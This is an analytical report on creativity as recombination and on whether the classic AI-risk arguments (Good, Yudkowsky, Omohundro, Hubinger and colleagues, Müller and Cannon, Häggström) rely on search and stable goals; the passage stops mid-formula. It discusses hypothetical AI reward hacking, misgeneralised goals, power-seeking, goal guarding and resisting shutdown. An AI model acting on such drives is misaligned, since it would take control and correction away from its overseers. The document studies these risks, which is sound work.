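# How AI risk arguments change if creativity is recombination

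## Creativity as recombination, and the case for AI risk in outline

Creativity research is the study, within psychology and cognitive science, of how people come up with new and worthwhile ideas. One of its oldest answers is recombination, in which existing ideas are joined in an unfamiliar way to form a new one. The literature on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) developed separately, and in its best-known arguments intelligence is the power to search for outcomes that satisfy a goal and to bring them about. Few authors have asked whether those arguments still apply, and with the same force, if very capable AI systems turn out to invent by recombining what they already have.

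### Three kinds of creativity

Discussions of creativity usually use the vocabulary of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden 2004) defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. The idea need only be new to the person who has it. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve has been creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden sorts creativity into three kinds, according to the sort of surprise it causes.

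Combinational creativity, or recombination, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, cartoonists drew Ken Livingstone, the first elected Mayor of London, with the crest and tail of a newt. To get the joke, a reader has to know something about politics and amphibians, and that Livingstone was fond of newts.

Exploratory creativity finds new things inside an existing style or theory. Boden calls the style or theory a conceptual space, meaning the set of ideas that its concepts and rules allow. For example, a portraitist in Leicester Square might discover that their way of sketching can catch the hint of a smile, which the style had always allowed.

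Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, making previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's examples include graphics programs that make random changes to their own rules and display the resulting images to a person, who picks the ones to breed from. Some offspring bear no visible relation to their parents.

In that last case the program makes the changes and a person chooses among the results. Boden thinks choosing is harder, because nobody can state their aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to apply them. Choosing is also the harder part of combination, since a computer could produce novel pairings "till Kingdom come" and almost none would be interesting. We can therefore distinguish the generator in a creative process, which produces candidates, from the selector, which picks the ones to keep. In computer science, search means generating candidates and keeping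 those that score well on some criterion. The selector can be automatic in some fields, and Boden mentions programs that locate leaks in oil pipelines. A verifiable domain is a field where anyone can check a proposed answer easily and reliably, as with formal proofs in mathematics.

Boden treats exploration and transformation as different in kind from combination. Other writers hold that all invention is combination, so their claim depends more on what they mean by "combining".

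### How combination works

Arthur Koestler made a stronger claim in *The Act of Creation* (1964). He wrote that creation does not make something out of nothing but "uncovers, selects, reshuffles, combines" what already exists. He called this bisociation, and defined it as perceiving a situation or idea in "two self-consistent but habitually incompatible frames of reference" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2013). The newt cartoon would be a simple case, because the drawing belongs to both London politics and pond life, and each frame makes sense on its own terms. Koestler applied the idea to humour, science and art, but as a theory it explains little. A reviewer signing as S. C. H. admired the book's erudition but found no definite answer to how or why the bisociative act takes place.

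The psychologist Dedre Gentner did offer a mechanism, at least for analogy. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) represents a person's knowledge as objects, attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow". A relation links two or more, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system first pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. They then drop the attributes, such as the sun being yellow, and try to carry the relations across, so that the electron revolves around the nucleus.

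Some relations fail to make the trip. "More massive than" carries over to the atom and "hotter than" does not, though both have the same form. Gentner explains the difference by what she calls the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. For the solar system the connections are those of Newtonian mechanics,

F = G·m₁·m₂ / R² = m₁·a₁ = m₂·a₂

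where F is the gravitational force, G the gravitational constant, R the distance between planet and sun, and m and a their masses and accelerations. Make the planet heavier than the sun and the sun has to go round the planet. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit therefore hang together, and an equation of the same shape, with electric charges in the force term, ties together their counterparts in the atom. Temperature appears nowhere in it, so it stays behind.

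*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) points out that an analogy of this kind yields only candidate inferences, which may be false. People have to check them for consistency, against known facts about the target, and sometimes for relevance to a goal. The planetary analogy for the atom failed in part, since physicists gave up the orbits when quantum mechanics arrived. Thinking of the right comparison in the first place is also difficult, though less so for experts in their own fields. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to argue a case by analogy and could have drawn on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film when the case resembled it on the surface, but 30 percent did when only the underlying structure matched.

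In conceptual blending, a theory developed by Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, a person takes selected structure from two "input spaces" and builds a new space from it, whereas an analogy projects structure from one domain onto another. The "generic space" is an abstract description of what the inputs have in common. A person can "run" the blend by asking what would follow if it were real, and it may then show properties that neither input has. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that a language model produced from the economist Adam Smith and bacteria. The generic space is a population of independent agents whose local signals produce order without central control. The blend is a "market colony", which takes division of labour from Smith, evolves its own exchange protocols and spreads its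 practices by contagion. The benchmark's format marks the last two properties as emergent, though this seems generous for contagion, since bacteria are already known for spreading that way.

### Properties that neither part has

Psychologists have a stricter test for whether a property is new, and their stock example is the pet fish. A typical pet is a cat or a dog and a typical fish is a cod or a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish or a guppy, which is a poor example of either category. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, credits the example to Osherson and Smith, who raised it in 1981 as a problem for theories that derive the meaning of a phrase from its words. *A natural cure for the pet fish problem* observes that people also expect pet fish to live in bowls, though neither pets nor fish normally do.

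Hampton (1996), in *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts*, defines an emergent attribute as one that people judge true of a combination but of neither constituent. To count such attributes, Hampton had some volunteers list the properties of categories such as pets, birds, and pets that are also birds, and had others rate how important each property was to each category. Under strict scoring, only 3 of the 174 attributes were emergent. Most of the examples he found under more lenient scoring, such as pet birds living in cages, came from memory. People think of a parrot and report what they know about parrots, which Hampton does not count as creative thinking.

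The results were very different when Hampton asked people to imagine things that do not exist, such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. Fruit rots, but furniture has to last. Some volunteers invented a fruit that took a very long time to decay, others accepted furniture that needed regular replacement, and others left the fruit growing on its vine in the living room. Over nine such pairs, Hampton counted roughly 170 emergent attributes against 220 that belonged mainly to one of the parts. The count was rough, he did the classifying himself, and there were only nineteen participants, but loose scoring alone cannot explain the gap between 3 in 174 and nearly half. The new properties appeared where the parts conflicted and people had to work out how to reconcile them, so separate lists of facts about fruit and furniture would not have included the vine in the living room.

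### A worked example: fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, proposed a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome by combining published papers. In Raynaud's, the blood supply to the fingers and other extremities shuts down, typically in the cold.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for this kind of discovery, describes Swanson's steps. He began with the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells did not deform easily. This led him to search research on blood factors in general for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. There he found that dietary fish oil lowers blood viscosity and makes red cells more deformable. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a third link, platelet clumping, which is high in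 Raynaud's patients and which a fatty acid in fish oil reduces.

One group of researchers had findings about Raynaud's patients, another had findings about fish oil, and the state of the blood linked the two. Together, the findings imply that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, a hypothesis that nobody had published. The two sets of papers did not cite each other. Swanson called the result "undiscovered public knowledge", which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains as published knowledge buried in fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. In Boden's terms this is only combination, because Swanson changed no rule of medicine and added no observation.

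The test came soon afterwards, in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing which, and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Among patients with the primary form, which occurs without another disease, five of eleven on fish oil stopped having attacks under test conditions at the six- or twelve-week visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form did not benefit.

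Swanson (1989), in the letter *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his method. That seems fair, though the medical finding is modest, because the trial was small and its main results only just reached statistical significance. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, looked for later work and found five papers on the subject. Three were about text mining, one was the trial itself, and the fifth reported no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disorder.

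Wren also repeated the search by computer, over almost 13 million medical records. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by the number of links it shared with Raynaud's. That is close to the top in a network of 112,805 diseases, drugs, genes and other items, but no laboratory would run a thousand clinical trials to reach it. Wren argues that such indirect connections are extremely abundant and that the difficulty is telling which are informative. In 1986 Swanson selected fish oil using his own judgement, and because medicine is not a verifiable domain, checking his choice took several months of tests in which patients put their hands in cold water.

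### The case for AI risk

The argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic has many versions. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two that have been especially influential, one about AI systems that seek power and one about runaway progress. Set out as premises, the two together come to this:

1. AI systems can become far more capable than people.
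2. This may happen fast.
3. Capable systems may have goals that we did not intend.
4. Most goals give a system reasons to seek power.
5. Such systems could succeed against us.

Premise 1 requires only that systems be very good at the tasks that help in gaining power, which Bales and colleagues suggest calling "supercapability" rather than "superintelligence". It does not require machines to be conscious, or intelligence to be a single quantity.

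Premise 2 draws on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. The rest of the argument can hold without an explosion, because slow progress could also lead to systems far more capable than people, though it would leave more time to notice trouble and respond.

Premise 3 draws on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis alone establishes only a possibility, so defenders of the premise add reasons why training might produce goals that the designers never wanted. One is that designers reward the wrong thing. For example, a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Another is that a goal that suits the training environment can lead to the wrong behavior elsewhere. A system that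 had learned to gather shields against monsters kept gathering them where there were no monsters. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that a system intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals and revise the bad ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history threatened whole populations and never revised their goals.

Premise 4 is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, an AI system whose only aim was to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search through possible proofs. It could also prove more theorems if nobody switched it off.

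Superior ability is one of several ways premise 5 could hold. Software is easy to copy, so many moderately capable systems might cooperate to the same effect. People may also hand over power voluntarily, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Catastrophe would follow if such systems then competed with humans for resources or tried to stop humans from interfering. Developers might deploy them anyway, under pressure from competitors or because the systems had appeared safe in testing.

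Bales and colleagues advise treating the argument as showing that the risk is plausible, which is well short of proof, and estimates of the danger vary widely among people who accept much of the reasoning. They also point out that the orthogonality thesis, as defended by its best-known proponent, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, assumes that intelligence means skill at finding the means to an end. On this view, the end comes first, and ideas matter because they serve it. The creativity researchers' accounts do not assume that order. Gentner lists relevance to a goal as a test of a good analogy, but one that applies only sometimes.

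## What the classic risk arguments assume about intelligence

Writers on AI risk have meant several things by intelligence, and skill at finding the means to an end is only one of them. Three claims recur in their work, sometimes within a single sentence:

- The results claim: an intelligent system does well at a wide range of tasks, however it works inside.
- The search claim: it does well by searching, so somewhere inside it generates candidate answers or plans and keeps those that score best.
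- The goal claim: its abilities serve a goal that stays the same as the system becomes more capable.

A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A program that plays checkers from a table of stored moves could win every game without searching. Boden's graphics programs take part in a search, but the person at the screen chooses, and that person's tastes may change. Recombination explains how ideas arise, so it conflicts most directly with the search claim. It affects the other two claims only if systems that invent by recombining get worse results or lack stable goals.

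### Intelligence as results

The statistician I. J. Good gave the intelligence explosion its name. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

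This definition concerns only results. Good did not say whether the machine would search, and he wrote little about what it would want, though he added the proviso that it should be docile enough to tell us how to control it. He also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this was a great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

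The argument does require the machine to invent, and Good had a theory of invention. He supposed that a word or idea corresponds to an "assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together for about half a second. When an assembly dies down, it leaves smaller groups of neurons active, typically for about ten seconds. If enough of these smaller groups are active at once, they can set off an assembly that has never fired before. The connections between them then strengthen, which makes the new assembly permanent. Good thought this happens whenever we learn something or create a new concept. For example, buses and ferries are both associated with fares, and if they share enough associations like this, the brain may form a new assembly for the whole cluster, which we would call "vehicle". Most of the preparation is unconscious, so the result feels like a flash of inspiration.

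This is a theory of recombination, though Good did not use the word. He even allowed for something like Hampton's emergent attributes, because an assembly built largely from parts of older ones would also contain neurons that belonged to none of them. Good admitted that the neuroscience was speculative. Still, he both named the intelligence explosion and believed that new concepts form out of pieces of old ones. He saw no conflict between the two ideas, but he did not examine whether there was one. He did not connect the way concepts form to the rate at which machines could improve each other anywhere in his paper.

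Good recognized that a machine can get results through shortcuts. A chess program might beat a grandmaster with an opening trap stored in its memory. He called such a win "a hollow victory" and proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game. By his count, this gives 1,440 starting positions, far more than a program could conveniently learn openings for. The new test still measures only results, but over a wider range of situations.

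Later definitions are just as broad. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence, from the 1990s, describes an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it more generally as exceeding human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and explicitly leaves open how it might be built. Under either definition, a machine would have to come up with new scientific ideas to qualify, but it could do so by recombination if the ideas were good enough.

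Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, condensed more than 70 definitions into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This definition is also about results. The goals it mentions are part of the test, so an agent could score well by pursuing whatever goal each environment rewarded, without having a goal of its own that it keeps from one environment to the next.

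### Measuring results in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, tried to put a number on results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them by preference. Optimization power is how small a target a process hits within that set. To calculate it, we count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

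bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached / all possible outcomes)

A process that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes has hit a target of 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, which is 10 bits. Each halving of the target adds one bit. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second best of eight outcomes is 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. A one-in-a-million result is 19.9 bits.

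In Yudkowsky's example, someone who reordered the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Every play is trivially a recombination of letters, and its score on this measure is the same whether the playwright shuffled, revised or had a sudden inspiration. A commenter suggested that the roughness of the space an optimizer has to search should matter. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to describe the space relative to any particular search method.

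The score depends on the ranking. We can treat the 112,805 items in Wren's network as the possible treatments to try for Raynaud's syndrome. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared links, so on that ranking Swanson's choice of fish oil scores −log₂(1,025/112,805), or about 6.8 bits. As a hypothetical, if we ranked the items by how much they help patients and only nine others helped at least as much as fish oil, the same choice would score about 13.5 bits.

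This can be abused, because an observer can invent a ranking after the event. Any sequence of 30 coin flips is one of 2³⁰ possibilities, so a mind that had wanted exactly that sequence would have achieved 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute preferences to something only if describing what it wants and how powerful it is lets us describe future events more briefly than we could otherwise. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because describing its preferences and power would be no shorter than saying "it always lands heads".

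Other objections are harder to meet. *How to measure optimisation power* questions whether the definition is rigorous, since nobody has specified what a million random tries would consist of. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the formula leaves out how many attempts a process made, which is a common way to judge the process. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits. "Efficient" takes into account the resources used to reach the result, and "cross-domain" excludes a program that excels only at chess. He conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to compare cruder methods with.

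The formula's denominator is a problem for creativity because the set of possible outcomes has to be fixed before counting. That is easy for letters on a page, but transformational creativity, in Boden's sense, makes ideas possible that were not possible before, and the measure cannot score an idea that was missing from the set. A defender of the measure could count arrangements of matter instead of ideas, since every invention that anyone could build is some arrangement of matter. The resulting number would be hopeless to calculate, but Yudkowsky had already accepted that limitation. The measure therefore still works as a definition, though it offers little help in judging whether a given machine is creative.

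### Search inside the system

Good's definition and Yudkowsky's formula can both be applied without looking inside a system. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, instead defines an optimizer by its internal process. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because it does no such search.

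The bottle cap would score fairly high on the bits measure, because the water could be in many places and nearly all of it is in the bottle. Yudkowsky could exclude the cap by the rule that excludes the coin, since a mechanical description is enough. But that rule depends on which description is most useful to an observer, and he noted that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals. Hubinger and colleagues wanted a criterion based on a system's internal workings. They worried that training might produce a system with its own internal search, aimed at a different objective from the one the designers trained it on. This worry makes sense only if the system runs a search that the objective can guide.

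An example Yudkowsky gave in the comments under his post illustrates this difference. Researchers had recently produced a program that plays provably correct checkers from the usual starting position. Yudkowsky argued that if an easy solution meant a problem needed no optimization power, then checkers would now need none, because the program solves it as automatically as water runs downhill. He used this to argue that the measure should exclude effort, and he counted the program as the most powerful optimizer possible for checkers. That is right if optimizers are judged by results. Under the definition used by Hubinger and colleagues, whether the program is an optimizer depends on how much it computes during the game and how much it looks up.

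A machine that invents by recombination raises a similar doubt. If it joined stored ideas into useful new ones without ever comparing candidates against an objective, it could meet Good's definition but not the one in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Such a machine may be hard to build, since the useful combinations have to be chosen somehow, and Boden found that choosing them is harder than producing them. But the choosing could happen outside the machine. In Swanson's case, he first judged the combination himself, and a clinical trial later tested it.

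In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom roughly equates intelligence with skill at finding means, and observes that "intelligent search for instrumentally optimal plans and policies" can serve any goal. This combines the claim that intelligence works by search with the claim that the goal is separate from whatever mechanism finds the plans. The orthogonality thesis needs only the second claim, since a machine that found excellent plans by analogy with old ones could presumably use them for any goal too.

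### A goal that stays the same

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro relied most heavily on the goal claim. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, so it does not include the search claim.

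His argument uses the theory of rational choice from economics. An agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is, and it has beliefs about how likely each outcome is to follow from each action. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a. A rational agent takes the action with the highest total.

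Omohundro expects AI systems to behave like this because the alternatives waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position by its own standards. Evolution removes such flaws only where animals run into them. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for all of them in advance, and would have reason to state its goals clearly so that later versions of itself kept to them.

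An agent would also have reason to protect its goals. If somebody changed a book-loving agent into one that wanted to burn books, its future actions would be terrible by its present standards. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, such as an agent that adds a taste for revenge to its utility function and lets others know, to deter attacks. But he expected that systems would ordinarily guard their goals, resist anyone who tried to switch them off, and acquire resources. Without careful design, he said, even a chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

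Omohundro gave reasons for thinking that a system with a goal would make that goal consistent and then defend it. He included having a goal in his definition of intelligence rather than arguing for it. A critic who doubts the definition can accept everything he says about circular preferences and still not expect the chess robot to resist being turned off.

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, lists creativity as one of four drives, alongside efficiency, self-preservation and acquisition. He describes it as a drive to find new subgoals that increase utility. He expected it to lead to new concepts, theorems and devices, according to the abstract of Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. In the talk he suggested that music, love and poetry could arise in the same way, particularly if a system's goals were open-ended. He thought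 this drive pushed in a much more human direction than the other three. But the new ideas are still means, since the system invents subgoals and judges them by a utility function that doesn't change.

Omohundro's summary of rational choice also includes a step that he covers only briefly, in which the agent identifies the actions it could take. The expected utility formula ranks these actions but doesn't explain how the agent thought of them, which is the part that creativity researchers study. Recombination could explain this step without changing the rest of the theory, since an agent might think of its options by combining old ideas and then choose among them by expected utility.

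The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies less on the word "intelligence" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they model the world accurately enough to predict how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The first property concerns results, while the other two involve objectives and something close to search, since planning usually means weighing options. Because Carlsmith lists the properties separately, a reader can accept that AI systems will make discoveries and still ask for evidence that they will plan.

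### Does the argument use two senses of intelligence?

The objection that an intelligent system could revise its bad goals is part of a broader objection that the case for AI risk fails because it conflates different notions of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true when read charitably, but that the first is about general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

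They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People reflect on their goals, sometimes for ethical reasons, and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a poor way to spend a life. A machine that greatly exceeded us in virtually every domain should also be able to reconsider its goals.

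Both premises could instead concern instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo is already better than any human at the board game Go, and it threatens nobody. The program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to learn that electricity, money and human opponents also affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

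Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can widen its frame that far would not also ask whether its goal is worth having. In their example, believers in the standard argument expect a vastly improved Go program to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage through bad design or bad use, but they regard that as a different problem from superintelligence.

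Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He is hard pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal. A superintelligent machine could certainly reflect on its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. But it would need a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and the standard it has is its current goal.

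Häggström illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone asks it whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The machine considers which goal would lead to more paperclips, so in most situations it keeps the one it has. But a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it could find, and offer instead to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise, if the machine took up ecosystem preservation. The machine would then change its goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

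He answers the point about the Go program by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". The program can consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, but it will not come to believe this, because utility for this program means games won, and in that sense the thought is false. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

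Häggström has the better case on the charge of ambiguity. The general in Müller and Cannon's example reconsiders every battle but never stops trying to win the war. An agent can keep widening the frame indefinitely, revising its view of which means are sensible, without changing its final goal. Müller and Cannon's objection needs a further reason to think that reflecting on means would lead an agent to reflect on its ends.

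Häggström discusses one such reason, which is that there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and that would compel any agent who knew them to act accordingly. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. If it does, his paperclip machine would drop its goal, and he admits that his argument is then somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Even so, uncertainty about morality would lower the probability of catastrophe, not eliminate it. He put the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 percent.

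The argument depends more on the assumption of a stable final goal than this exchange suggests. Häggström attributes the human habit of changing goals to confusion, and he leaves open whether humans have final goals at all. If they do not, the only example of general intelligence available in 2021 did not fit the assumption. He can still say that a machine might fit it, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires. Neither paper tries to settle the empirical question of whether the machines people build will fit it.

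Neither paper discusses creativity, but the ability to change frames looks much like recombination. A Go program that recognized the relevance of its power supply would be combining two bodies of knowledge that the rules of Go keep apart, much as Koestler's bisociation joins two frames of reference. If this comparison is right, skill at recombination would provide the step that Müller and Cannon thought a purely instrumental machine could not take, but it would not provide the goal.

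### Which premises need which claims

Some of the five premises set out earlier rely on the three claims much more than others do. Premises 1 and 2 are about what AI systems can do. Premise 2 is more demanding because the intelligence explosion requires systems to do well at AI research, which includes thinking of methods nobody has tried. How they think of these methods may affect the speed of the explosion, but Good's argument doesn't require them to do it by search.

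Premise 3 requires systems to have goals and keep them long enough to act on them. Only the version in *Risks from Learned Optimization* also requires an internal search. Premise 4 depends most on the claim about goals, since an agent whose goals changed every hour would gain little from saving money for next year. It normally also assumes some planning, because the agent has to see that money or survival would help. Premise 5 requires systems to get results against human opposition. A long campaign would require a stable goal, but none is necessary if people simply hand over control.

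Replacing search with recombination therefore does not affect most of the argument. To weaken premises 1, 2 and 5, a critic would have to show that recombination cannot produce good enough results. To weaken premises 3 and 4, the critic would have to show that systems that invent this way lack lasting goals. The table below is this report's own analysis.

| Premise | Results claim | Search claim | Goal claim |
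|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems can become far more capable than people | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 2. This may happen fast | Needed, for AI research above all | Not needed, though the method of invention may affect the speed | Not needed |
| 3. Capable systems may have goals that we did not intend | Needed only because the premise concerns capable systems | Needed in Hubinger and colleagues' version | Needed, at least for as long as the system acts on the goal |
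| 4. Most goals give a system reasons to seek power | Needed in part: the system must see that power would help | Needed in a weak form, as planning | Needed |
| 5. Such systems could succeed against us | Needed, unless people hand over control | Not needed | Needed for a sustained campaign, but not if people hand over control |

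## First view: recombination is a kind of search, so the arguments stand

Few of the five premises need the search claim, so a defender of the risk arguments could give it up, but proponents of the first view keep it. They argue that someone who joins old ideas and keeps the combinations that work is searching, because search means generating candidates and selecting among them. If so, a machine that invents by recombining is also searching, and even the versions of the argument that rely on search survive.

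Yudkowsky came closest to stating this view. The rest of its support comes from creativity researchers who were not writing about catastrophic risk, so the link between their work and the risk arguments is an inference.

### A creative idea has to be good at something

Yudkowsky's essay *Lawful Creativity* (2008) argues that every creative act must follow at least one rule, which is that it must be good by some criterion. He is answering the popular belief that creativity means breaking rules. For example, whoever first tamed fire broke the rule of running away from it because it is dangerous. If creative people could break any rule, there would seem to be little hope of a theory about them.

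Yudkowsky defines a creative surprise as an idea that ranks high in your preference ordering but low in your search ordering, meaning that you would like it very much but would have taken a long time to try it. An engine that burns petrol to move a buggy is an example. It is a good way to travel, but an engineer in the age of horses would have put burning vehicles near the bottom of the list of designs to try. Filling the buggy with petrol and setting it alight would not count, because the explosion serves no purpose. Nor is it enough for something to be improbable, since a one-in-a-million quantum event is improbable too.

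A creative solution can use any means that still serves the goal. A person who needs food can drive to a restaurant instead of a supermarket, or grow vegetables, but deciding to starve is not a creative solution. Yudkowsky accepts that people sometimes change their values and count the change as moral progress, but argues that some criterion must make the new values better, or any other change would be just as good. *Lawful Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky and Grognor, lists the essay in a series arguing that even thinking outside the box is "essentially lawful".

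This argument is convincing about what makes an idea creative, but it doesn't settle who has to hold the criterion. The surprise at the engine depends on the engineer's two orderings, which may be quite different from the inventor's. A criterion has to enter the process somewhere. With Boden's graphics programs, the person at the screen supplied it, but the goal claim holds only if the criterion is inside the machine.

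### A formal model of creative search

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turned Boden's informal account into a model with four main parts:

- U, the universe, contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished, including an empty one.
- R is the set of rules that define a conceptual space, such as the rules for harmonising a chorale in the style of Bach.
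- T is the traversal strategy, a particular creator's way of getting from the concepts found so far to new ones.
- E is the evaluation, which picks out the concepts that are any good.

The conceptual space is the part of U that satisfies R. Exploratory creativity means starting from the empty concept, applying T repeatedly, and keeping the results that score well under E.

Boden did not separate R from T. Separating them lets us say that an expert organist who harmonises a chorale at first sight and a student who struggles with the same tune share R but differ in T. A concept can satisfy R but be unreachable with a given T, in which case the creator needs a better technique and can keep the same rules. T may also produce concepts that break R, which Wiggins calls aberration. If some of those concepts are valuable, it makes sense to widen R to include them.

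Transformational creativity is then exploration one level up. R and T are sets of rules written in some language, so a creator can search through possible sets of rules just as it searched through possible chorales. This higher-level search has its own rules, strategy and evaluation. In the simplest case, a new set of rules is valuable if it gives access to at least one new concept that is valuable under the original E. Wiggins illustrates this with August Kekulé's work on benzene. Kekulé changed the rules for what a molecule could look like by allowing carbon atoms to form rings as well as chains. But the new theory was still judged by whether it explained the chemical data.

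Combination can also be described as search. *A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (Wiggins, 2019) treats two conceptual spaces as one larger space, which is always possible because both lie inside U. *Connotation in Computational Creativity* (Johnson, 2012) describes combination as exploring the outer product of the two spaces, meaning every pairing of an idea from one with an idea from the other. Swanson's discovery would then be a search through pairings of findings about Raynaud's patients with findings about diet.

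This is the best support for the first view. The model describes all three of Boden's kinds of creativity as search, and in the benzene example the rules change while the criterion stays fixed. Häggström's paperclip machine likewise judges a proposed new goal by its old one. But the model doesn't require E to stay fixed. In 2006, Wiggins asked how discovering new ideas might change the evaluation itself and left the question to future work, as the 2019 version does in the same words.

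### Variation without foresight

Psychologists reached a similar view by a different route. In 1960 Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention: people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, test them, and keep the ones that do. After decades of defending the theory, Simonton (2022) reviews it in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* and admits that he distorted it by treating "blind" as if it meant "random". A variation is blind to the extent that its creator does not know in advance how useful it will be. For example, if someone tries options in a fixed order with no idea which will work, the variations are completely blind but not random.

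Simonton scores the creativity of an idea, as its creator experiences it, by the formula

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

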